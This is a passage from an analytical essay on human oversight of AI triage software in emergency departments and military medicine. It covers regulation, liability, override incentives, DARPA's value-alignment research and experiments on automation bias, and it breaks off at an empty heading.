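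Urgent decisions make the last condition hard to meet. In its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, the FDA considers a clinician making a time-critical decision unlikely to have time to review a recommendation independently. Software intended for such decisions therefore generally remains a device, even if it displays its reasons. The revision relaxed the FDA's approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but this does not exempt software whose users have no time to check it.

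The FDA's reasoning applies well to emergency triage. A nurse with two minutes can see that a model gave weight to Mrs Hale's pulse and temperature, but she can't work out whether it weighs them correctly for an 82-year-old on a beta blocker. In the United States, software can be exempt from device regulation if a professional can genuinely review its advice, whereas in the EU, allowing that review is one of the requirements for a high-risk system.

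Classifying triage software as a medical device puts duties on the manufacturer, such as showing that the software is safe and works as intended. It does not require a hospital to give nurses time to review the software's output or to let them override it.

The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986, a federal law, binds hospitals directly. It requires a hospital with an emergency department to give a medical screening examination to anyone who comes for emergency care, and triage does not count as that examination. A hospital could make Mrs Hale wait because software rated her level 5, but it could not turn her away without this examination.

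The Department of Health and Human Services added a rule on discrimination by "patient care decision support tools" in 2024. It applies to providers that receive federal health funding, which includes almost every hospital. These providers must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. These duties took effect in May 2025.

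The rule covers paper charts for ranking ventilator patients as well as learned models, because a tool does not have to be automated. TriageGO uses age and sex, so a hospital that adopted it would have to consider both. But the rule requires hospitals to look only for variables that measure a protected trait. A SOFA score contains none, so a hospital following the rule might not flag it, despite the evidence of racial bias in existing risk scores. The general ban on discrimination still applies to that score.

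### State law and union promises

State laws on medical AI often put a professional in charge without protecting them from liability. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates. Since January 2025, California has allowed only qualified health professionals to decide for an insurer that care is not medically necessary, but that law does not cover emergency departments.

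Older nursing laws may protect a nurse better. In Texas, a nurse may refuse to do something that would violate the state's nursing rules if she gives that reason at the time, and her employer may not retaliate. A nurse who believed that level 3 was unsafe for Mrs Hale could argue that accepting it would have broken her professional duty. The law was not written with AI in mind, and her argument would be weaker if she had only a vague feeling that the patient looked ill.

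A promise like UMass Memorial's, that nurses will not get into trouble for overriding KATE, can protect a nurse from her managers, and she can enforce it more easily if it is in her union's contract. The promise does not bind a patient who sues or a state nursing board that investigates a complaint.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Suppose the software recommends level 3, the nurse accepts it, and Mrs Hale collapses in the waiting room. In a negligence case, her family would generally have to show that the nurse fell below the standard of a reasonably competent triage nurse and that this caused the harm. The software's recommendation would not excuse the nurse if a competent nurse would have noticed the mottled skin and acted on it. If Mrs Hale had shown no sign of serious illness, the nurse might not be negligent even though the software was wrong.

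If the software recommends level 2 and the nurse lowers it to level 3, the legal test is the same, and a reasonable override can turn out badly without being negligent. But the family's lawyer has a log showing that the software flagged the danger at 2:14 and the nurse overruled it at 2:15. Her reasons may be recorded only as three words chosen from a menu. The log makes the mistake look more obvious than it was, especially if nobody mentions that 200 other warnings that month were false alarms.

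Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) argue in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that under American law, a doctor who gives standard care is generally safe from liability whatever the AI recommended, while a doctor who departs from it is liable if the patient is harmed. This encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes its advice when the usual treatment is wrong. The incentive could reverse if using AI became part of standard care, because ignoring it might then count as a departure from that standard.

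Hospitals usually pay for their employees' negligence, so a nurse seldom pays damages herself. She may still face discipline, a complaint to the nursing board or years of waiting for a trial, and these can influence her decisions at the desk. Write *p* for the probability she gives to the recommendation being wrong, *F* for the blame she expects if she follows wrong advice, and *R* for the blame if she rejects sound advice. Overriding lowers her expected blame only if *p* × *F* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *R*, which means

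*p* > *R* / (*F* + *R*).

If a reviewer expects as much blame for rejecting sound advice as for following bad advice, she protects herself by overriding the software whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If she expects three times as much blame for rejecting sound advice, overriding protects her only when she is more than 75% sure the software is wrong.

The threshold that best serves the patient is lower. If under-triage is five times as harmful as over-triage, the same calculation with harm in place of blame gives 1 / (5 + 1), or about 17%. A nurse who saw a 40% chance that level 3 was not urgent enough for Mrs Hale should therefore choose a more urgent level for the patient's sake, even though accepting level 3 would minimise the nurse's own expected blame.

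In practice, blame for an override depends on whether it raises or lowers the patient's urgency. Patients rarely complain about being seen too soon, and someone who waits longer because another patient was over-triaged will find it hard to prove what caused the delay. Fear of a lawsuit is therefore more likely to discourage nurses from lowering urgency than from raising it. Nurses can be discouraged from doing either if they fear a manager who monitors the override rate.

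### What mock jurors decided

Courts have decided few cases about medical AI. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) therefore draws on American lawsuits over older software for guidance. Experiments with hypothetical cases indicate more directly how people assign blame.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults, acting as jurors, to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants blamed doctors less for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce blame, so the results are more favorable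 to doctors who use AI than the analysis by Price, Gerke and Cohen suggests.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite mistake in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Participants read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if AI had flagged the abnormality than if AI had missed it too. Learning how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient toward the radiologist. A hospital that measures its software's false alarms could therefore protect its nurses as well as its patients, because jurors who know most of the month's warnings were wrong can see why a nurse dismissed one.

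Both experiments were about doctors. Triage nurses decide faster and have less power in the hospital. Jurors might excuse them more readily for either reason, or might expect them to have deferred. The participants also judged short written cases, without the expert witnesses or group deliberation of a real trial.

Legislators may remove much of the risk of liability in a declared emergency. In April 2020, New York gave hospitals and their staff immunity from many negligence claims over care during the COVID-19 emergency, though not for gross negligence. The state repealed the law a year later. Such immunity protects a triage team equally whether it follows or rejects a score, but it leaves families of wrongly ranked patients with little chance of compensation.

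### Override rights that staff cannot use

For *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (2026), Mao, Liu and colleagues interviewed 18 triage nurses at two Shanghai hospitals in late 2025, ten of whom had used an AI triage system. Those ten could change the system's result when they disagreed, but no clear rule set the limits of that right. One nurse did not know whether she or the AI was supposed to take the lead. Another asked who would be responsible if a nurse followed the system strictly and the patient's care was delayed.

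Mao and colleagues argue that when responsibility is unclear, junior nurses may follow the AI because they lack experience, while senior nurses, who could correct it, hesitate for fear of a dispute afterwards. If so, the uncertainty discourages overrides by the nurses most likely to get them right. The interviews are weak evidence for this, since none of the published quotations describes a senior nurse holding back. Head nurses also helped recruit the participants, who may therefore have been careful about what they said.

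In the Shanghai pilot that Jiang and colleagues described, the nurse was formally responsible for the final decision. This settles who leads, but it can make the problem of blame worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compared people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails.

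A hospital might give a triage nurse the right to override the software, but only three minutes per patient, no explanation of how the software reached its answer, and a manager who dislikes long queues. If she accepts a wrong recommendation, the record shows that she confirmed it, and the hospital and the developer can both point out that she was free to reject it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people generally cannot do the oversight the policies require. It adds that these policies can also make a faulty system look acceptable.

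Override rights still have value. The Dutch nurses who took calls about chest discomfort used theirs to cut dangerous misses almost in half. Removing the right would leave a nurse responsible for patients without any power to protect them. The argument is strongest against hospitals that grant the right but make it too slow or risky to use. A court or regulator could ask how long nurses had to decide, what information they could see, how often they overrode the system, and what happened to those who did.

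The scoping review *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine* reports a concern that developers may escape liability by warning users in advance that their software can make errors. Proposals in the literature include shared responsibility among everyone who develops and deploys a system, a compensation fund financed by fees, and strict liability, under which developers pay damages even when they are not at fault. According to the review, policymakers may need to cap damages so that liability does not discourage innovation.

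The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A patient harmed by defective software will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but she must still show that the software was defective and caused the harm. The manufacturer remains fully liable to her even if someone else, such as a nurse who missed the error, contributed to the harm. A wrong triage level does not prove a defect, since even good software makes mistakes. The EU has no matching law on fault-based claims over AI, because the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. National law will therefore still determine whether the nurse was negligent and whether the manufacturer can recover part of the damages from the nurse's hospital.

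## Casualty triage in the armed forces

The EU AI Act's oversight rules do not cover purely military AI, such as a triage program on a medic's tablet. Conditions near the front also rule out most other safeguards, because the medic often works alone, with no senior doctor present and no time for an appeal. Armed forces instead rely mainly on repeated triage, in which several people examine the same casualty on the way to a hospital and each can change the category.

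### From the point of injury to the hospital

Treatment starts where the casualty falls, usually with a tourniquet that the wounded soldier or a comrade puts on. While the unit is under fire, a medic does little beyond stopping heavy bleeding and getting people behind cover. Triage begins once the shooting has eased enough for the medic to sort casualties.

NATO armies group the care that follows into four levels, or roles. Role 1 is the unit's own medical care, including an aid station with a doctor or physician assistant. Role 2 adds a small surgical team that can stop internal bleeding. Role 3 is a hospital in the war zone with specialists and intensive care, and role 4 is a full hospital far from the fighting, often in the casualty's own country. Staff at each role sort arriving casualties again. A helicopter may skip a role, which saves time but removes one of these checks.

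Each casualty has two labels, a triage category and an evacuation precedence. The triage category sets the order of treatment. Immediate casualties need help within minutes, delayed ones can wait some hours for surgery, minimal ones can wait longer or look after themselves, and expectant ones usually come last. The evacuation precedence sets the order in which people leave. In the American system, transport should collect urgent casualties within an hour, priority casualties within four hours and routine ones within 24. The two labels can differ in urgency. For example, a soldier whose airway a medic has just opened may need nothing more from the medic but still need a surgeon within the hour.

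Private Lund, an invented soldier, is one of eight people wounded in a drone attack. A metal fragment has hit him in the left side. He is talking, his pulse is 96, and the software on the medic's tablet recommends "delayed", which the medic accepts. Forty minutes later, at the aid station, Lund is pale and his pulse is 130. The physician assistant changes his category to "immediate", and a surgeon at the next stop finds a torn spleen.

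When a casualty's triage category changes, the first category may have been wrong, or it may have been right at the time and the bleeding then got worse. A unit that counted every change as a software error would therefore include some categories that were right when assigned.

### Who may change a category

Whoever takes over a casualty may generally assign a higher or lower triage category without asking the previous medic. When many casualties reach a surgical unit at once, one triage officer sorts them. *Emergency War Surgery*, the American military's surgical handbook, says this officer should ideally be a surgeon with experience of combat wounds, though that surgeon may also be the person the operating room can least spare.

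Evacuation decisions involve more people. In the US Army, the senior soldier present sets the evacuation precedence on the advice of the senior medical person at the scene, because the choice depends on the tactical situation as well as the wound. Other commanders decide whether to risk an aircraft and its crew. The physician assistant can move Lund to immediate on her own authority, but she can't dispatch a helicopter. Evacuation is about the closest thing to a joint decision near the front, and it concerns transport rather than medical priority.

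A committee would be too slow. At the Washington State teams' median of 102 seconds per patient, three people would need about 14 minutes to triage the eight casualties in Lund's group, and a soldier with a severed artery in the thigh can bleed to death in a few minutes. A small unit may also have only one medic, and anyone else she asked to vote would be busy fighting or treating the wounded.

### How much repeated triage can correct

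Later triage can correct an under-triaged casualty only if the casualty is still alive. Write *s* for the share of wrongly sorted casualties who survive until the next stage, and *c* for the share of those whom the staff there then move to the right category. If both stay the same throughout, two later stages correct a share

*s* × *c* + *s* × (1 − *c*) × *s* × *c*.

Suppose medics under-triage 100 casualties and staff at each later stage correct 60% of the mistakes they see. If nobody dies on the way, staff correct 84 of the 100 mistakes over two stages. If a fifth of the casualties still in the wrong category die before each stage, the figure falls to 63. If evacuation slows and two fifths die before each stage, it falls to 45. Better reviewers at the surgical unit can make up only part of that loss, because some casualties die before reaching them.

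The formula also assumes that each stage's assessment is independent of the earlier ones. In practice, the casualty arrives with a card that records the earlier findings, and a busy clinician may read "delayed" before examining the casualty. If every stage runs the same software on the same record, the software will tend to repeat its first recommendation. New vital signs help, as they did for Lund. Staff could also choose a category before reading the old one, but they still need the rest of the card, which records when the tourniquet went on and which drugs the casualty has had.

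Repeating triage does less to remedy over-triage. A surgeon who finds that a soldier did not need the last helicopter seat can lower the soldier's category, but by then the casualty who needed the seat has waited an hour.

### When communications fail

A medic with a working radio can escalate a case by describing the casualty to a doctor, who may be hundreds of miles away. Hills, jamming or an order to keep radio silence can cut off this contact. The medic then follows standing orders, which set out what she may do without asking. The triage category she has assigned stands until somebody examines the casualty again. A sensible rule would require her to recheck every delayed casualty after a fixed interval, whether or not anyone calls.

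In Ukraine, drones have made evacuation so dangerous that wounded soldiers may wait many hours for it, sometimes days. The same medic then triages the casualty again, so she is checking her own decision while exhausted. She may well miss what she missed the first time, though a falling blood pressure can still lead her to change the decision.

If the connection drops, a triage program on a remote server stops producing recommendations, and the medic can see that it has stopped. A program on the medic's tablet keeps working, but its figures for free beds and helicopters may be hours old. If a recommendation depends on those figures, the screen should show how old they are.

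### The Geneva rule

Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 governs the order in which armies treat wounded soldiers, including captured enemies. It states that "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment" and forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality, race, religion, political opinions or similar criteria. A medic faced with an enemy who has internal bleeding and a soldier from their own side who has a broken wrist must treat the enemy first. The Second Convention repeats the rule for war at sea. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the United States has signed but not ratified, applies the same principle to wounded civilians.

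The convention does not define an urgent medical reason. The expectant category seems to fit because it depends on the casualty's chance of survival and on how much care the treatment would take from other patients, although it can put the most desperate casualty last. Military need is harder to reconcile with the text. *Emergency War Surgery* has long listed returning as many soldiers as possible to combat among the goals of military medicine. Treating a lightly wounded gunner before a dying man because the unit needs its gun would serve that goal, but the reason would not be medical.

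A model trained on records from past wars could break the rule without anyone intending it. If medics in those wars treated their own side first, the model might recommend doing the same. A reviewer would probably not notice this from a single case, because each recommendation would look like an ordinary judgment about a wound.

### American policy on weapons and on medicine

The best-known American policy on human judgment over military AI, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, is about weapons. The directive, revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. *What is Human in Judgment?*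 (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, May 2026) still cited it as a policy that ensures human oversight of force.

The directive does not cover a program that recommends leaving a soldier to die, because the program is not a weapon. No medical directive seems to have an equivalent requirement. The department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, apply more widely. They hold personnel responsible for using AI with appropriate judgment and care, and call for systems that people can switch off. But they don't specify who may overrule a triage recommendation, or whether a program may assign a category before a medic has looked at it.

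The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* asks states to train people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. The wording is broad enough to include medics. The declaration is not legally binding, though according to Kahn and colleagues, nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024.

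### In the Moment

The most developed military research on AI triage is In the Moment, a program that studies when people would hand the decision over to an AI. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced it in March 2022. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes the program as starting from decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no right answer exists. Ordinary AI testing doesn't work for these decisions because it compares a system's output with a correct answer, so In the Moment compares the system with people instead.

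The idea came from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where a tumor ends, but developers can still test software that draws the boundary. They check whether its line falls within the range of the experts' lines. DARPA wanted to test triage algorithms in a similar way, by mapping the choices of trusted medics and checking where an algorithm's choices fall among them.

In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (2024), Matt Turek, who managed the program, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. He contrasts this with the usual practice of judging a system by technical measures such as its error rate.

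DARPA divided the work among the teams listed in *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measured how people decide. Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research built the algorithms, and CACI ran the evaluation. The University of Maryland and the Institute for Defense Analyses advised on law, ethics and policy. Turek expected the research to support both fully automated decisions and semi-automated ones that a person could override.

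Some researchers in the program lean toward full automation. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, quote the program's aim of algorithms that take "human-off-the-loop" responsibility in areas such as combat triage. They argue that such systems are urgently needed where a decision must be made within seconds and human oversight would take too long. Their argument is strongest for a medic with more casualties than one person can treat, and weaker for later decisions at an aid station, where a clinician will examine the casualty anyway.

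### Measuring a medic's priorities and steering the AI

The researchers first had to find out which priorities matter. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes an early set of triage scenarios. The researchers took its attributes, such as risk aversion, from earlier literature and interviews with triage experts. Each answer to a scenario showed a high or low level of an attribute. A person's answers over many scenarios gave a profile, which the researchers could use as a target for an AI.

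A simple way to steer a language model is to describe the desired attribute in its instructions. Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, tested this with six attributes: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. In one scenario, a car has hit both a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief has the worse injuries. The unsteered model chose to treat the thief first for that reason. When instructed to give high weight to moral desert, the same model chose the other person first because he had more "moral merit".

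Across the scenarios, the four language models in the test matched the target in 66% to 75% of choices when steered and about 50% when not. A rate near 50% is expected without steering, because each attribute had a high and a low target, and a model that gives the same answer for both will match only one. A different kind of model, which scores how relevant a value is to each option, reached 83%.

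Kitware later split the decision into two steps, described in its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. A language model rates how strongly each option reflects an attribute, and the program then uses ordinary arithmetic to pick the option closest to the person's profile. Suppose a medic scores 0.9 out of 1 for merit focus, meaning she gives great weight to who was to blame. The model rates "treat the thief first" at 0.1 and "treat the other man first" at 0.8. These ratings are 0.8 and 0.1 away from her score, so the program picks treating the other man first. For a medic who scores 0.2, the distances are 0.1 and 0.6, so it picks treating the thief first.

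This is easier to check than a single answer from a language model, because a reviewer can see the ratings and redo the subtraction. But the reviewer can't tell from the calculation whether the target was good or whether the description of the injuries was correct.

### Would medics delegate to it?

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports the main evaluation with military medical personnel. The researchers recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, 52 of them combat medics. The analysis covers 64 of the 75, and the slides give no reason for the difference.

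The evaluation measured four attributes:

- merit focus, or how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened
- affiliation focus, or how far someone favors patients with closer ties to their own unit
- personal safety, or how far someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous
- search or stay, or how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

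Each participant first responded to scenarios, and their answers produced a profile. The researchers then showed the participant decisions from an AI steered toward that profile, an AI steered away from it and an unsteered baseline. The participant rated how much they trusted each decision-maker and chose which to delegate to.

People trusted an AI more when its decisions resembled their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the AI matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. Squaring these correlations shows that similarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust, so most of it must come from other things about the decisions or the participants.

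Participants forced to choose between the steered AI and the baseline chose the steered one 85% of the time. A forced choice counts a slight preference the same as a strong one, so this figure can sound much stronger than a correlation of 0.23. It also does not show how many participants would have preferred to keep the decision themselves. DARPA's 2022 plan included a human triage professional as a comparison, but the delegation result in the slides compares one AI with another.

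The authors all worked on the program, including McVay, who led the evaluation team at CACI, and staff of Kitware, which built decision-makers for it. The slides declare no conflicts of interest. The figures may still be right, but independent researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on them.

The pilot study by Smith and colleagues, which also had program funding, found a similar pattern in a different group, 263 civilians without medical training who responded to simulated triage scenarios. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI made the same choice as the participant. Explanations mattered mostly when the two already agreed, which suggests that they strengthened existing trust rather than persuading doubters. This is a weakness in explanations meant to help people find mistakes.

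Britain ran its own trials with the same methods at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 account from Dstl, the British defense ministry's laboratory. Medics reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and decided whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI, so their general opinions about AI did not affect their answers. The account gives no results.

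None of this measures whether a medic would catch a wrong recommendation, because the scenarios have no agreed right answer. Real triage involves questions of priority, such as whether to treat a friend or a stranger first, and questions of fact, such as whether Lund's spleen is bleeding. An AI that shared his medic's priorities exactly could still miss the bleeding.

A medic who feels that a program shares her priorities might check it less closely, making the miss harder to catch. None of these studies tested this. A trial could do so by putting the same clinical mistakes into the recommendations of a steered AI and an unsteered one, then counting how many the medics reject from each.

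### Two attributes that clash with the Geneva rule

Merit focus and affiliation focus fit awkwardly into a military triage system. In the thief scenario, the model's answer was closer to the Geneva rule before steering. Steering made the model pass over the worse injury for a non-medical reason. If the thief were an enemy soldier who had planted a bomb and the other man were a victim of the bomb, a medic who followed the steered recommendation would break Article 12.

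The case for considering affiliation is strongest when casualties need treatment equally urgently. Dstl describes its affiliation test as this kind of choice, between people with comparable injuries. The convention gives no method for breaking ties, but choosing one's own soldier over an enemy with the same wound is hard to reconcile with the ban on distinctions by nationality. Choosing a soldier from one's own unit over one from an allied unit is less serious, but unit membership is still not an urgent medical reason. Treating the nearest casualty first or drawing lots would avoid the problem.

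Researchers can reasonably reply that they measure these preferences without recommending them. Medics have loyalties regardless of what the convention requires, and an army that knew how strong those loyalties were could train medics to resist them. Developers could also set a measured preference to zero in a triage system.

But the program's test of success favors matching the AI to the medic. A medic with a strong affiliation focus will score as better aligned with an AI that favors her unit, and the evidence above suggests she will tend to trust it more. An AI with that setting would apply the preference to every casualty it sorts, whereas a medic who helps her friends first affects only the casualties in front of her. A court could also read the setting in the configuration file.

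A lawful system could let medics adjust how readily it searches for more casualties while preventing merit and affiliation from affecting who is treated first. Some medics would then trust it less. That seems acceptable, because medics' willingness to delegate to a system does not justify treating casualties in an unlawful order.

Potential quality of life, a factor in the British trials, raises the same difficulty. The University of California's ventilator plan barred triage officers from considering it. The Geneva rule would require a medical justification for considering it, and the expectation that a patient will enjoy life less is not obviously one.

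### The second phase moves to cybersecurity

DARPA's original plan was for the second phase to move from small-unit triage to mass-casualty events, which would have been closer to the problem of many patients and few staff. Kitware reports that the phase, which began in April 2025, instead extends the work to cybersecurity, where an AI has to balance keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping systems running. Researchers are also trying to match several attributes at once. The British trials show that work on triage continued during this time.

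The second phase raises the target from 60% to 85%, and Kitware has described this figure in two ways. In one account, it is the share of cases in which people prefer a steered AI to a baseline. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI. Reaching 85% by the second measure would be a far bigger achievement. The medics' 85% supports only the first, since they were choosing between two programs.

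### How people respond to unreliable military advice

Experiments on military judgment come closer to testing whether people catch errors, though they concern targets rather than patients. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played a drone operator. They saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

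When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58% of cases in the first experiment (135 people from a university sample) and 67% in the second (423 American adults online). Their accuracy on these disagreements fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41%, which is below chance, in the second. The robot disagreed only half the time, so the loss over the whole task was roughly half as large.

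The robot warned participants that it could make mistakes and told them that the decision was theirs. But they never learned whether an answer had been right, so they had no way to discover that the advice was worthless. A medic who sends a casualty off in a helicopter often doesn't learn whether the decision was right either. Holbrook and colleagues mention emergency triage as a decision people make without knowing its outcome.

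Still, the task was a memory test with symbols, which the researchers chose to make people unsure. A medic who is unsure can take a pulse again. The study also did not require participants to be soldiers or clinicians, and people with relevant training might be less likely to abandon a correct answer.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a larger and more varied sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from a human analyst or an AI described as either thoroughly tested or still in training.

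Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure is not comparable with those for the drone task, because it includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them and they had no reason to change. Among people receiving AI advice, the estimated rate of changing was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. A short course on AI could therefore make some reviewers more deferential if it gave them confidence without showing them how the software fails. The survey did not test this, since it compared different people and did not train anyone.

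People's confidence in their own ability also affected how often they changed their answers. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. When the human and AI advisers were both described as thoroughly tested, people followed the human more often, but when both were described as still in training, they followed the AI more often.

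### Studies with cadets and serving personnel

Horowitz and Kahn argued that ordinary adults could stand in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. Their later work with cadets gives some reason to doubt this. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets showed less automation bias and better calibrated trust. Defense One (2026) reports that they were less than half as likely to follow mistaken advice and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI.

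The result is encouraging, but training may not fully explain it. The public took the survey by mid-2023 and the cadets two years later, when young people had far more experience of chatbots making things up. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, for a small course bonus, and those who did may have been the more careful ones. The cadets were also students answering a 12-minute questionnaire, and fatigue, fear or an officer waiting for an answer could change how they treat advice.

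"Black Box Warfare", a larger study whose abstract Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a rebuilt version of a real targeting system's interface. Participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust, rather than automation bias. The aversion was strongest when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Explanations reduced it and led participants to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

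Differences between the tasks could explain why this seems to contradict the drone experiments. The American participants were unsure what they had seen and had nothing else to go on. The Israeli personnel judged proposed strikes and could refuse one because the expected harm to civilians was too high, which protects people even if the algorithm was right about the target. Refusing advice in triage offers no similar protection, because a medic who denies priority to one casualty gives it to another.

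Military accidents have involved both too much trust in automated systems and too little. In 2003, errors in the automated identification system of the Patriot, an American air defense missile, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An army that trained its medics only to distrust the software would prepare them for errors like the Patriot's but leave them open to rejecting correct output, as the Vincennes crew did.

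## Whether clinicians catch wrong advice: the experiments

Most people in the military experiments judged aircraft, targets or strikes. Other researchers have tested doctors in a similar way, by mixing wrong advice with sound advice and recording how the doctors responded to each. In one experiment, intensive care doctors stopped five out of six dangerous recommendations. In another, inexperienced radiologists gave the right answer only a fifth of the time when the software was wrong. This gap is limited evidence about the doctors themselves, because the experiments differed in how obvious the errors were, how long people had to decide, and what counted as catching an error.

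### Sepsis patients in a simulated intensive care unit

The most realistic test was at Imperial College London, where Festor, Nagendran and colleagues had 38 intensive care doctors each see six simulated patients with sepsis (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 2025). The room had a mannequin to examine, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart with blood results, and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors assessed each patient, prescribed hourly doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline (a drug that raises blood pressure), and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion.

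A screen showed the AI's doses only after that. The doctor could then change the prescription and ask a senior colleague for help again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine from giving the AI's doses automatically.

The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI, and gave each doctor four safe ones and two unsafe ones. The first was always safe, so that the doctors would begin with some trust in the system. The researchers also told the doctors that the system had performed well on past records but that nobody had tested it on new patients, which may have made them more cautious.

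The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (about 63) and 29% of the 152 safe ones (about 44), so roughly two in five of the recommendations they stopped were safe. The break-even calculation for overrides uses these rates.

Festor and colleagues also estimate that 92% of unsafe recommendations would be stopped. This includes cases where the doctor would have let the recommendation through but asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior doctor would have rejected it. The abstract compares the 92% with 29% for safe recommendations, which is misleading because the 29% leaves out requests for help. Doctors asked for help after 36% of safe recommendations, so including these requests would raise the figure to between 36% and 65%.

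The 92% figure also depends on a senior doctor being free. Junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors. In the earlier queue example, one senior doctor could not keep up once emergency department staff escalated more than one patient in six. A shift of juniors who asked as often as those in the simulation would overwhelm that doctor almost immediately.

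When help is available, asking for it seems to make up for inexperience. Junior doctors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations themselves, and seniors stopped 83%. With requests for help included, the figures were 94% for juniors and 91% for seniors. Both differences between juniors and seniors could easily be chance. The share of doctors who wanted help rose from 40% before they saw the AI's doses to 57% after they saw unsafe ones, so unsafe advice prompted some of the requests.

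### Why 83% is probably too high

The unsafe doses were extreme. In one case, the AI recommended a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may have made the doctors look better at stopping unsafe advice than they are. The equivalent in triage would be software rating an unconscious patient level 5. Mrs Hale's level 3, which should have been level 2, is much harder to spot.

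The researchers also allowed the doctors about seven minutes per patient and set no deadline for a decision. The doctors had no other patients waiting and nobody interrupted them, whereas a triage nurse may have two minutes and a full waiting room.

The 29% may also overstate the doctors' mistakes. No one knows the ideal dose of either drug for a given patient with sepsis, and the doctors' own first prescriptions varied widely for the same patient. Some of the doctors who stopped a "safe" recommendation may have had a reasonable alternative in mind.

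A doctor could reject the AI's dose as dangerous and still move their own toward it. The doctors changed their prescriptions in 46% of all cases after seeing the AI's doses. Unsafe advice moved their noradrenaline doses by more on average than safe advice did (0.08 against 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute), partly because the unsafe doses were further from what the doctors had first prescribed.

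The simulation also included a small test of pressure from a colleague. Each doctor had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse followed a script and tried three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it. Two people are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a colleague who trusts the software can persuade a doctor to accept unsafe advice the doctor had already rejected. This matters for triage teams because their members discuss the same advice.

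### What the doctors looked at

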